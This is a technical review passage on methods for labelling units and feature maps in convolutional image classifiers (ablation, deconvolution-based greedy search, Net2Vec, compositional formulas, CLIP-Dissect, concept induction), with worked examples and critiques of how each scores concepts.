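### Which units the network relies on

To find out which units affect the network's answer, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used ablation, which other researchers later applied to scene classifiers. They recorded how far the score for the correct object class fell without each unit. For unit j, the average fall over the set I of all images of a class is

δⱼ = (1/|I|) Σᵢ (sᵢ − sᵢʲ)

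where sᵢ is the normal score for image i and sᵢʲ is the score without the unit. They called a unit "discriminative" for a class if δⱼ was more than two standard deviations, with the standard deviation taken over the 256 values of δ for that class. On average, nine units per class met this standard. For cars there were seven.

A cut-off of this kind picks out the units with the largest effects even if those effects are small, so removing the units together was the more convincing test. The average class score was 69.2 with all units in place. Removing the nine or so discriminative units lowered it by 48.6, while removing all the others, about 247, lowered it by 28.8. That is roughly 5.4 points per discriminative unit against 0.12 for each of the rest. Each class score depends most on a few units, but the others matter as a group. These falls in score don't show how often the network would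 have named a different object.

According to the annotators, about 40% of the discriminative units responded to a part, compared with 7% of all units. Another 30% responded to other patterns, mostly pieces or groups of parts, and 4% to background. For 18%, the annotators found no consistent pattern. The first version of the study reported about 60%, but it counted a unit as responding to a part if its AP was above 30, and so relied on the regressor.

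Units that respond to parts are therefore much more likely than others to matter for classification, but most still have little effect individually. If 40% of the nine units that matter for a class respond to parts, that is about four of the 18 or so part units that the annotators identified per class. Removing any one of the other 14 would change the score only slightly. A part label is some evidence that the network relies on a unit, but assuming so would be wrong in most cases.

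### Are useful parts the ones that get detectors?

The researchers applied the same formula to the parts themselves. They blacked out all the pixels of a part, instead of setting a unit's map to zero, and measured the fall in the object's score. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, but windows mattered most for buses, whose wheels are often hidden in these photographs. Torsos mattered a lot for horses and cows and less for cats and dogs, perhaps because many pictures of pets are close-ups of the face. The method is imperfect because the outline of the blacked-out part remains visible and can still help the network.

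Parts that mattered more tended to have a higher average precision (AP) in layer 5, with a correlation of 0.65. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say this supports their finding that the network learns only some of the parts. Training may therefore produce detectors for the parts that are most useful for recognising an object.

Size is a serious problem for this interpretation. Blacking out a large part removes more of the object, and how much a part mattered had a correlation of 0.87 with its size. Size in turn has a correlation of 0.7 with AP. A partial correlation estimates what remains of the link between two quantities once a third is held fixed:

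(0.65 − 0.87 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.12

The published figures are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to somewhat above 0.2. Whatever the exact value, most of the correlation of 0.65 could arise because large parts are easier to detect and their absence harms classification more. A fairer comparison would black out equal areas on the part and elsewhere on each object.

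## How is a concept scored when several feature maps share it?

If a network spreads a concept over several feature maps, each map may score low even though together they cover the concept well. For example, the genetic algorithm got its best score for cows' heads by combining 34 units. Scoring a group of maps avoids this problem, but the researcher must decide how to choose the group. Xie and colleagues choose a new group for every image, so a high score from their method means much less than one from *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), which learns one set of weights for each concept and tests it on new images.

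### Adding one map at a time

Xie and colleagues combined maps because a single map can respond inconsistently. They projected one AlexNet map back onto three photographs of cats. In the first, the highlighted pixels suggested that the map responds to a cat's face or fur. In the second, the pixels were unrelated to the cat, and in the third, they matched no clear concept.

They used deconvolution, the method Zeiler and Fergus used to visualise feature maps. The researcher sets all the other activations in the layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse. Max pooling has no exact reverse because it keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the program stores a "switch" during the forward pass that records where that value was. If a 2×2 neighbourhood contains 1, 7, 3 and 2, pooling keeps the 7. On the way back, the projected value goes to the 7's position and the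 other three positions get zero. A ReLU then sets negative values to zero, the layer's filters run in reverse, and the same steps repeat until the projection reaches the pixels.

To score a group of maps in an image, Xie and colleagues add up the maps' projections and compute the IoU between the pixels that the sum highlights and the concept mask. They find a good group with a greedy search, which never removes a map once it has been added. The search scores all 256 maps of the last convolutional layer individually and keeps the best one. It then repeatedly adds whichever remaining map raises the score most, and stops when the best addition raises the score by 0.01 or less.

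Suppose a mask has 100 pixels and the projections of three maps do not overlap. Map A covers 50 pixels inside the mask and 10 outside, map B covers 30 inside and 20 outside, and map C covers 10 inside and 30 outside.

| Group | Pixels inside the mask | Pixels outside | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 50/110 = 0.45 |
| A and B | 80 | 30 | 80/130 = 0.62 |
| A, B and C | 90 | 60 | 90/160 = 0.56 |

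The search picks A, adds B and stops, because C would lower the score.

In general, adding a map raises the score if the ratio of new pixels it covers inside the mask to new pixels it covers outside is greater than the current score. For C, this ratio is 10/30 = 0.33, which is below the current score of 0.62. If the current score were 0.2, C would raise it, even though three quarters of the pixels it adds are outside the mask. The search therefore accepts inaccurate maps most easily for concepts that the maps cover badly.

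The greedy search can also miss the best group. Suppose a mask has 100 pixels, and one map covers exactly its left half and another exactly its right half. Each map scores 0.5 alone, and together they score 1. If a third map covers 60 of the mask's pixels and 10 outside it, that map scores 0.55 and the search adds it first. The 10 outside pixels then stay in the group, so the score can't rise above 100/110 = 0.91.

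Xie and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on Places365 and adapted to 16 of ADE20K's scene classes. They ran the search on 800 images, 50 from each class, which contained 370 different concepts. The mean score was 0.315 and the median 0.284, and the middle half of the scores lay between 0.174 and 0.429. Each map in a group has to add more than 0.01 to the score, so a concept with the mean score can involve at most 31 of the 256 maps.

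In one bedroom photograph, the bed scored 0.802, and its projection covered most of the bed and little else. A typical match in this study is recognisable but messy. The chair, for example, scored 0.287, close to the median, and the selected maps covered most of it, including its legs and back, but also lines and textures on the wall and floor around it. The stairs scored 0.225, the lowest of the eight annotated concepts, because the maps missed some of the stairs and covered parts of the wall and door beside them.

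### Does the score measure recognition?

Xie and colleagues define maps that recognise a concept as maps that are active only because the concept is present. The score does not establish this, because the method chooses maps that fit the concept mask for an image and then reports how well they fit that same mask. It does not test the chosen maps on other images. The group for "bed" in one bedroom image may have no maps in common with the group for "bed" in another, and both could still score 0.8.

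With 256 maps, such a search can score fairly well by chance. In an invented example, a concept covers 20 of the 169 positions on a 13×13 grid, and each of the 256 maps is active at 5 random positions. On average, three maps will have 3 of their 5 active positions inside the concept. Together, these three would cover about 8 of the concept's positions and 6 positions outside it, for an IoU of about 8/(20 + 6) = 0.31. That is slightly above the median in the study, and the search could still add more maps.

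The example shows that the chance level could be far above zero. But 0.31 is not an estimate of the chance level in the study, because real maps are not random and their projections cover larger areas than single positions. Xie and colleagues could have measured the chance level by running the search with masks from other images, or on an untrained network. They report neither comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of a score of 0.3 comes from the network and how much from the search.

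The search also uses only images that contain the concept, so a chair's score would stay the same even if its maps were just as active in images without chairs. Network Dissection includes images without the concept, which makes its test harder and partly explains its lower scores.

The score also favours large concepts. If a group of maps highlights the whole image, the overlap is the concept's entire mask and the union is the entire image, so the IoU equals the concept's share of the image. A floor that fills 30% of a photograph would score 0.30, above the median, and a wall that fills 45% would score 0.45, in the top quarter. A lamp that fills 1% would score 0.01. Floors and ceilings did score well in practice, averaging 0.585 and 0.559 in airport terminals. These averages are probably higher than highlighting the whole image would give, since neither concept is likely to fill half of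 a typical photograph, but part of their advantage over small objects comes from the formula. A simple way to see how much is to subtract each concept's share of the image from its score.

### Can deconvolution show what a map responds to?

Even if the search were fair, its input might be misleading, because deconvolution uses the pooling switches as well as the activity of the chosen map, and the switches come from the whole network's response to the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested which of the two matters more in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They ran an image through AlexNet, kept its switches fixed, and projected back separately from the most active unit, a random unit, and a random mixture of all units. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly when the projection started from the deepest layers. They concluded that such pictures depend mainly on the stored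 switches and are poor descriptions of individual units.

They also measured how well deconvolution picks out the main object in a photograph, using 4,276 images with hand-made outlines. A standard program turned each projection into an outline of the object. The average IoU for AlexNet was 0.483. The same program reached 0.463 when given a fixed blurry blob instead of a projection, so deconvolution did little better than guessing that the object is in the middle. A projection based on the network's true gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, reached 0.571.

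Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain why the pictures look convincing anyway in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. A filter with random weights responds positively to an image patch only if it happens to resemble the patch a little. Adding together many filters that respond cancels their differences and leaves something that looks like the patch. The switches indicate which filters responded at each place, because pooling usually keeps a positive value if there is one. The ReLU in the backward pass keeps the filters from cancelling each other out. Deconvolution can therefore redraw much of the input even if the network has learned nothing.

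Experiments by Nie and colleagues agree with this. In a small network with random weights, deconvolution produced noise, but after they added a max pooling layer it produced a recognisable cat. In a random VGG-16, it reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. In a trained VGG-16, only some patches survived, so training does affect the projection, but the class from which it started made little difference. They checked this on 10,000 images by comparing the projections for two random classes. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a type of fur hat, and the projection stayed almost the same.

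These results do not fully apply to Xie and colleagues' method. The object-outlining test and Nie and colleagues' experiments on trained networks started from class scores, while Xie and colleagues started from maps in the last convolutional layer. Part of the theory for trained networks also depends on the fully connected layers, which a projection from a convolutional map does not pass through. The closest test is Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparison of units in AlexNet's last pooled layer, but they give example pictures rather than measurements. They also compared units at the same place in the image, but two maps that are active in different places will still have projections in different places.

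A map's active positions probably determine roughly where its projection falls, with the photograph supplying much of the visible detail. The texture and frame of the bed in Xie and colleagues' example are therefore weak evidence that the selected maps respond to textures or bed frames. The projection's fit to the bed may also depend on the brightness at which a pixel counts as highlighted, which the paper does not give. In a related type of projection, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that faint values spread over a much larger area than the visible picture. Enlarging the maps instead, as Network Dissection does, would give rougher outlines but make it clearer what the score measures.

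### Learning one weight for each unit

Fong and Vedaldi avoid both deconvolution and the choice of a new group for each image. For each concept, they learn one weight per unit from training images, then fix the weights and score them on images that they had kept back. They mainly tested an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with Broden as the probe dataset. The mask for concept c is

M(x) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

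Here Aₖ(x) is unit k's map, and Tₖ is its activation threshold, set to pick out the top 0.5% of the unit's activations, as in Network Dissection. The square bracket is 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position counts as part of the concept if this number is above 0.5, which happens when the weighted sum is positive.

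Suppose one unit responds to both dogs and horses, another to dogs' muzzles, and a third to horses, with weights for "dog" of 1.0, 0.8 and −1.5. On a dog's muzzle, the first two units are active, the sum is 1.8 and M is 0.86. On a horse, the first and third are active, the sum is −0.5 and M is 0.38, so the position does not count as dog. The negative weight makes it possible to use a unit that responds to both concepts. Xie and colleagues' search has no negative weights, so it cannot use one map to offset another's response.

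Training adjusts the weights to bring M close to the annotated masks. Most pixels are background, so M could match nearly all of them while missing the concept entirely. Fong and Vedaldi therefore make concept pixels count more. For a concept that covers 2% of the pixels on average, each concept pixel counts 0.98 and each background pixel 0.02, a ratio of 49 to 1.

They also trained the weights for a simpler task, which is to tell whether the concept is anywhere in the image:

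f(x) = σ( b + Σₖ wₖ · āₖ(x) )

where āₖ(x) is the average of unit k's map and b is a constant. They call this task classification and the first one segmentation. Only the classification test includes images without the concept. Half of its images contain the concept and half do not, so guessing gives 50%. The segmentation score pools pixels over many images, like Network Dissection's, but only over images that contain the concept.

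| | Xie and colleagues | Fong and Vedaldi, segmentation | Fong and Vedaldi, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| How maps combine | Sum of projections | Weighted sum of active positions | Weighted sum of average activations |
| Same units for every image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score comes from new images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Includes images without the concept | No | No | Yes |
| Measures where the concept is | Yes | Yes | No |

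Xie and colleagues' mean IoU of 0.315 is not comparable with a pooled IoU, because the mean gives every score equal weight, whereas pooling gives more weight to large objects. Suppose a large bed has an overlap of 8,000 pixels and a union of 10,000, and a distant bed has an overlap of 20 and a union of 100. Their IoUs are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5, but the pooled IoU is 8,020/10,100 = 0.79.

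### Do combinations beat single units?

Combinations of units usually did better than the best single unit. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights and chose the best single unit on the training images, then compared the two on held-out images. The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the single unit.

| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
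|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages include ties and tiny improvements as successes, but the average improvement was large. Combining units made segmentation about two to four times better in networks trained with human labels, and five to six times better in AlexNets trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as matching images to sounds. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the networks trained without human labels spread concepts over more units.

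When Fong and Vedaldi looked at the failures, they found a simple explanation for the fall from 91.6% to 75.7%. Most of the concepts for which a single unit did better had only 10 to 100 training images, or covered less than 1% of the image on average. With few images, the program can fit weights to accidental details that do not recur in new images. With very small objects, training becomes unstable, especially in later layers, whose maps are coarse. In classification, 103 of the 133 failures in layer 5 had 20 training examples or fewer. The fall could also be partly because concepts come closer to having their own units in later layers.

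Resolution also affected the comparison between networks. When both used their last convolutional layers, GoogLeNet, with 7×7 maps, did worse than VGG-16, with 14×14 maps. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14×14 maps did better than VGG-16.

To see how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and trained new weights for them. In segmentation, the average score for layer 5 peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed more units for most kinds of concept and usually stopped improving at around 50, though scenes needed only about 15.

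The number of units at which the score peaks depends on the training method and the amount of data as well as on the network, so a peak at 16 units does not show that a network represents an object with 16 units. The scores for parts and materials fell when more units were available, although giving the extra units a weight of zero would have preserved the earlier result. Fong and Vedaldi say that training is less stable with more weights to learn. The peak is better evidence that one unit is rarely enough than of the exact number needed.

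Single-unit scores are still a reasonable guide to which units would contribute most to a combination. For 82% of the concepts in layer 5, units with a higher individual IoU had a statistically significant tendency to get larger positive weights. However, a list of the units that Network Dissection ranks highest for "dog" leaves out units with negative weights.

### Units that several concepts share

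One unit in layer 5 was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. A person might call it a detector for farm-animal torsos, but Broden has no such concept, so the unit contributes to several concepts that Broden does annotate. Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each unit was the best single unit for. In segmentation, about 15% of the units in layer 1 were each the best for at least 20 concepts.

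Layer 5 has 256 units for the 682 concepts with masks, an average of 2.7 concepts per unit. But a substantial share of the units were not the best match for any concept, so the rest averaged more than 2.7. The units that were never the best match may still be useful to the network, since a unit could be second best for many concepts or respond to something that nobody annotated.

The weights can also be used to compare concepts. Each concept has a list of 256 weights in layer 5, and the cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if their weights are in the same proportions and about 0 if they are unrelated. In segmentation, the closest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73), which look like dogs. In classification, they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65), which appear in the same photographs as dogs.

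The closest concept to "wheel" in classification was "headlight", at 0.66. Photographs with headlights usually also show wheels, so the weights could classify wheels correctly by relying on units that respond to headlights. Unlike the segmentation test, the classification test includes images without the concept, but it cannot distinguish a response to the concept from a response to its usual surroundings. A stricter test would run the segmentation weights on images without the concept and count the pixels they wrongly mark.

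### Fitting a concept separately in each image

Using one set of weights per concept assumes that the network represents all examples of the concept in much the same way. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) question this assumption in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*. A distant car that is a few pixels on a road may activate different units from a nearby car with visible wheels and doors. They found that a single set of weights averages out the rarer versions of a concept even with only 50 to 100 training images.

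Mikriukov and colleagues' method, revised in 2025, is a version of Net2Vec that fits each image separately. For each image, it finds the weighted sum of a layer's maps that best reproduces the concept mask. On 950 photographs, the average IoU in MobileNetV3, a small network, was between 0.63 and 0.69, depending on the layer. These scores have the same weakness as Xie and colleagues' scores, because they were measured on the same images used to fit the weights. Mikriukov and colleagues accept this and say that they would not expect the weights from one image to work well on others.

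They study how the weights vary between images. If the weights for "car" form several clusters, the network may have several versions of the concept. In their tests, some clusters corresponded to nearby, middle-distance and distant cars. If the weights for "car", "bus" and "truck" overlap, the network may not separate these concepts clearly. Overlap can also come from the annotations, for example if annotators marked the same vehicle as both a car and a truck.

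The weights depend on the background as well as the object, because fitting them means separating the object from the rest of the photograph. Separating a cat from a sofa may need different units than separating it from a sofa and a dog. Searching for images with similar weights can therefore find cats in similar settings, such as in front of a monitor. It can also show that the network groups images differently than people do. A search that started from people playing baseball returned people doing other sports, such as skiing.

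The same kind of comparison would make Xie and colleagues' scores more informative. If the search chose mostly the same maps for "bed" in hundreds of bedrooms, that would be good evidence that those maps represent beds, but if it chose different maps each time, the high scores would probably be due more to the search. Xie and colleagues left finding out which maps each object needs to future work.

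### Separating concepts within a unit

Net2Vec starts with a list of concepts and finds the units that share them. Another approach is to replace the units with new ones that mix fewer concepts. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have often used sparse autoencoders for this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a layer's activations a and learns to rewrite them as a combination of a few items from a long list of "features":

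f = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Vf + d

Here f is the list of feature activations, â is the reconstruction of a, and W, V, b and d are learned in training. Training penalises the difference between a and â and keeps most of the features at zero, either by penalising their total activity or by allowing only the K largest to be active. Suppose one unit is active for both sheep and buses, a second only for sheep, and a third only for buses. The autoencoder can learn one feature for the first and second units, which both respond to sheep, and another for the first and third, which both respond to buses.

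Training a sparse autoencoder needs no concept masks, so the features are not fitted to the annotators' list of concepts. The features also have no names, so researchers have to label them afterwards, much as they label ordinary units. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) apply one labelling method both to channels of two ResNets and to sparse autoencoder features from CLIP, a model that compares images with text. They warn that labels based only on the strongest activations can be wrong for both channels and features. If the photographs that most activate a unit show cats in cartons, the label may be "cat" when the unit responds to the carton.

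Sparse autoencoders do not guarantee one feature per concept either. If an autoencoder learns separate features for nearby and distant cars, each will miss many cars and score low for "car", so scoring the whole concept will again require combining them.

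## What if no single annotated word fits a feature map?

Some units respond consistently to something the probe dataset has no word for. Fong and Vedaldi, for example, describe a unit that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Network Dissection can only assign annotated words, so its label for such a unit will be too narrow or too broad. One remedy is to join several annotated words into a formula. Other methods don't use concept masks and take their labels from ordinary English vocabulary or from a large hierarchy of classes.

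### Joining words into a formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps Network Dissection's scoring but lets a label be a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A pixel satisfies "water OR river" if it has either label, "water AND blue" if it has both, and "water AND NOT blue" if it is labelled water but not blue. The pixels that satisfy the formula form a mask, and the score is the IoU between this mask and the unit's active region.

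They tested the method on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with ADE20K as the probe dataset and 1,105 concepts. One unit received the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". To illustrate with invented numbers how such a formula is built, suppose the unit is active on 100 pixels.

| Formula | Pixels in the mask | Of these, active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
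| water | 250 | 60 | 60/290 = 0.21 |
| water OR river | 300 | 80 | 80/320 = 0.25 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 200 | 70 | 70/230 = 0.30 |

Adding "river" brings in 20 active pixels and 30 inactive ones. Excluding "blue" removes 10 active pixels and 90 inactive ones, so the score rises again.

Trying every formula is impractical, because 1,105 concepts and three ways of attaching each new one (OR, AND, AND NOT) give about 12 billion formulas of three concepts, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas found so far, extends each with every concept in all three ways, and keeps the ten best results for the next step. Each step tries only about 33,000 formulas.

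The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%, and rose little beyond that length. For some units, the formula changes the interpretation completely. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts, badminton courts and volleyball courts, but excludes football fields. The unit seems to respond to most kinds of sports field, and "bullring" was the single word that fitted best.

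### Why a longer formula always fits at least as well

A search that allows ten concepts also allows formulas with one, so raising the limit can't lower the best score. Some of the increase from 0.059 to 0.099 would therefore occur even if the extra words meant nothing.

A word can also join a label easily. As with the maps in Xie and colleagues' greedy search, adding a concept with OR raises the score if its ratio of useful to useless new pixels exceeds the current score. At a score of 0.059, a word can join the label even if the unit is inactive on 94% of the pixels it adds. An unrelated concept would usually fail this test, because each unit is active on only 0.5% of pixels overall. But with 1,105 concepts, some rare ones may pass by chance.

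La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, point out that the highest possible IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be of any length. A very long formula would be closer to a list of the places where the unit was active than to an explanation, and it would probably fail on new photographs. Mu and Andreas scored their formulas on the same images they used for the search. Searching on half of the images and scoring on the other half would show how much of the improvement carries over to new images.

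They did look at the formulas themselves. In a random sample of 128 units, they judged that 88 responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and the other 40 to at least some unrelated things. The 88 fell into three groups:

- For 50 units, the words in the formula were related, for example because they all named towers or things in bathrooms.
- For 28 units, the words seemed unrelated but the images had something in common. The formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
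- For 10 units, the formula narrowed a concept, as in the example of water that is not blue.

The rails example shows a limit of the method. A formula that looks like a random list may belong to a unit with a single clear theme or to one that responds to unrelated things, and someone has to look at the pictures to tell which.

Mu and Andreas found a modest positive correlation (0.31) between a unit's IoU score and the network's accuracy on images where the unit is active.

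### How often beam search missed the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula if the first part of that formula scores too low to be kept. For one unit, it returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, although the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. The search missed the better formula because it had not kept "white AND table" at an earlier step.

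La Rosa and Gilpin's method is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU among those up to a chosen length. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach. If another formula is certain to score higher, the method discards the partial formula and all its extensions.

The calculation is quick because the program often doesn't need to combine the masks. Suppose concept A covers 30 of a unit's active pixels and concept B covers 20. If no pixel has both labels, "A OR B" covers exactly 50. If some pixels have both, it covers between 30 and 50, and the program uses 50 as an optimistic estimate. Because this estimate is never too low, it can't cause the program to discard the best formula.

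La Rosa and Gilpin compared the results with those of a beam search that kept five formulas at each step, using Broden's concepts. The third column below, calculated from their percentages, leaves out cases where the two searches found different formulas with the same IoU. The last two columns are averages over the units for which the searches disagreed.

| Network | Units with a different formula | Units where beam search scored lower | IoU, beam search | IoU, best formula |
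|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search missed the best formula fairly often, but the formulas it found were nearly as good. Mu and Andreas kept ten formulas at each step instead of five, so their search may have missed the best one less often.

The ties show that the best IoU doesn't always determine what a unit responds to. Beam search gave one unit the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits only outside dining rooms. There is no evidence for this, because the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms. The guaranteed method returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

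The guarantee takes a lot of computing. With Broden, the method took an average of 5,768 seconds per unit, or about 34 days for a layer of 512 units processed one at a time. An ordinary beam search took about as long, but one guided by the same estimates took only 123 seconds per unit. Since the gain in IoU is so small, the faster search is probably good enough for most purposes.

### Labels without masks

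A formula can only use concepts that somebody has annotated. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) needs no annotations. It uses CLIP, the model that compares images with text, to score how well each word in any chosen list matches each photograph in any chosen set. The researcher then runs the same photographs through the network under study and records each unit's activation for each photograph. The unit's label is the word that best matches the photographs that activate it, with a deduction for words that match photographs in general. Without the deduction, a word like "indoors" might become the label for many units.

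CLIP-Dissect can label units with thousands of words that no segmentation dataset contains, but a long word list does not guarantee specific labels. *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues) used 20,000 common English words to label a layer of 64 units in a scene classifier, and got only 22 different labels. Several units shared the label "bedroom" or "restaurants". CLIP can also favour an object's name over its visible features. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds to stripes but is labelled "zebra".

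Three methods from 2026 try to improve on this. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) add a loop that invents new labels. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three highest-scoring concepts, and the method picks the label with the highest score. For one unit, the scoreboard began with names such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting".

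For a quarter of the units, the winning label was not in the starting vocabulary. To test the labels, Zaigrajew and colleagues measured the AUC, which is the chance that a unit is more active on a random picture of its label than on a random control picture. Guessing gives 0.5. LINE averaged 0.95 and CLIP-Dissect 0.84, but these averages include two networks that are not convolutional. For the four ResNets alone, the figures are 0.95 and 0.89. LINE has an advantage because it selects labels using the same image generator as the test. When LINE used a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

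Bouanani and colleagues deal with things that often appear together. One of their examples is a sparse autoencoder feature whose most activating photographs nearly all show spiders in webs. Other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures of spiders did not activate it strongly. Their method, contrastive semantic projection, pairs each activating photograph with a similar one that leaves the unit relatively inactive. CLIP represents each photograph as a list of numbers, φ⁺ for the activating one and φ⁻ for the other, and the method subtracts what they have in common:

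v = φ⁺ − γ (φ⁺ · φ⁻) φ⁻

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. Suppose, as a simplification, that the first number stands for "web" and the second for "spider". A spider in a web might be (0.6, 0.8), and a spider without a web (0, 1). The product φ⁺ · φ⁻ is 0.8, so with γ = 1 the result is (0.6, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.6, 0). "Spider" had the higher value before the subtraction, and only "web" is left after it. The method did in fact choose "spider web".

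Pictures generated from the method's labels activated the units a modest 6% more strongly, on average, than pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels. For ResNet-101, with the same list of candidate words, average activation rose from 36.2% to 37.1% of the unit's maximum. The subtraction can also remove too much. A feature that responded to elephants got the label "elephant tree", a kind of plant, because the contrasting photographs showed other animals and the method subtracted what all the animals had in common. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

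In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) allow that some units may have no clear meaning, so they leave out units whose strongest activations are not much higher than their typical ones. For each remaining unit, they take the 20 images that activate it most, crop each to the most active region, and group similar crops so that a unit can have several labels. They use CLIP to propose two labels per group. They then generate images of each label and count how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. One unit in ResNet-18 had the candidate labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the beard images activated it that strongly, compared with 98% of the coat images.

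In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, an average of 86.29% of the pictures passed, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect's labels. The new method's figure is inflated because Ji and colleagues discard labels with below-average results before averaging. Without this step the figure is 72.87%, which is a fairer comparison, although it still leaves out the units with no clear preference.

### What averaging a feature map leaves out

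LINE and contrastive semantic projection pool a unit's feature map into one number per image, and CLIP-Dissect also uses one number per unit and image. So unlike Network Dissection, which uses IoU, they don't test where in an image a unit is active.

Suppose a 7×7 map has a value of 9.8 at one position, on a lamp, and 0 at the other 48. Its average is 9.8/49 = 0.2. A map that is 0.2 everywhere has the same average, and so does a map with the 9.8 on the wall behind the lamp. If bedroom photographs with lamps activate all three units that produce these maps, all three could get the label "lamp". With a label from one of these methods, we know what kind of image activates a unit, but not which part of the image is responsible.

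Ji and colleagues use the feature map to crop the images, so location affects which labels they consider. But their final test measures only whether a generated picture activates the unit. A generated picture of a lamp will often include a table and a wall, so the test does not rule out that the unit is responding to the table or the wall.

### Labels from background knowledge

Some of the researchers behind Xie and colleagues' greedy search have since developed a method that uses annotations but no masks. It applies concept induction, which uses formal logic to find a description that fits one set of examples but not another, in this case images that activate a unit and images that don't.

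The background knowledge is a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. Dalal and colleagues link each ADE20K image to it by matching the names of annotated objects to class names. If an annotator listed a door in an image, the program links that image to the class "door", without using the door's outline or the scene label. The hierarchy lets the program use more general words than the annotators did. For example, if the activating images contain vans, buses and lorries, and the hierarchy lists these as vehicles, the program can describe them all as "vehicle".

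An image counts as activating if it produces at least 80% of the unit's highest activation, and as non-activating if it produces at most 20%. The program does not use the images in between. These cutoffs are a matter of judgement. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), which describes the first version of the method, tried three other ways of dividing the images and kept the 50 best descriptions for each unit. For one unit, these were reduced to 15 words, including "table", "floor", "window", "ceiling" and "chair", which would describe almost any furnished room. Later versions use only the best description.

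The program ranks descriptions by coverage, which is the share of images that a description sorts correctly:

coverage = (activating images that fit + non-activating images that don't fit) / all images in the two sets

Coverage is a weak test when few images activate the unit. Suppose 10 images activate it and 190 don't. A label that fits 9 of the first set and 5 of the second has a coverage of (9 + 185)/200 = 0.97, but a label that fits no images would still have a coverage of 190/200 = 0.95. In Dalal and colleagues' results, the label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images they collected for it activated the unit.

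### Testing the label on new images

The researchers therefore treat each label as a hypothesis. They search Google Images for the label, run the results through the network, and count the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images activate the unit. The search does not always return images of the intended concept. In the first version, "edifice" brought up pictures of a watch of that name.

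*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* applied the procedure to a network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene from another collection, SUN2012. It confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 units in a dense (fully connected) layer. For 29 of these, a statistical test on held-out images also found that the label's images activated the unit more strongly than other images did.

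| Label | Own images that activate the unit | Other images that activate it | Median activation, own images | Median activation, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowy mountain (unit 0) | 95.00% | 52.57% | 5.99 | 0.23 |
| Crosswalk | 81.25% | 23.42% | 3.20 | 0.00 |
| Skyscraper (unit 43) | 100.00% | 66.88% | 2.94 | 0.81 |
| Cars (unit 28) | 97.50% | 72.79% | 1.58 | 1.03 |
| Field (unit 50) | 83.75% | 66.54% | 0.98 | 0.73 |

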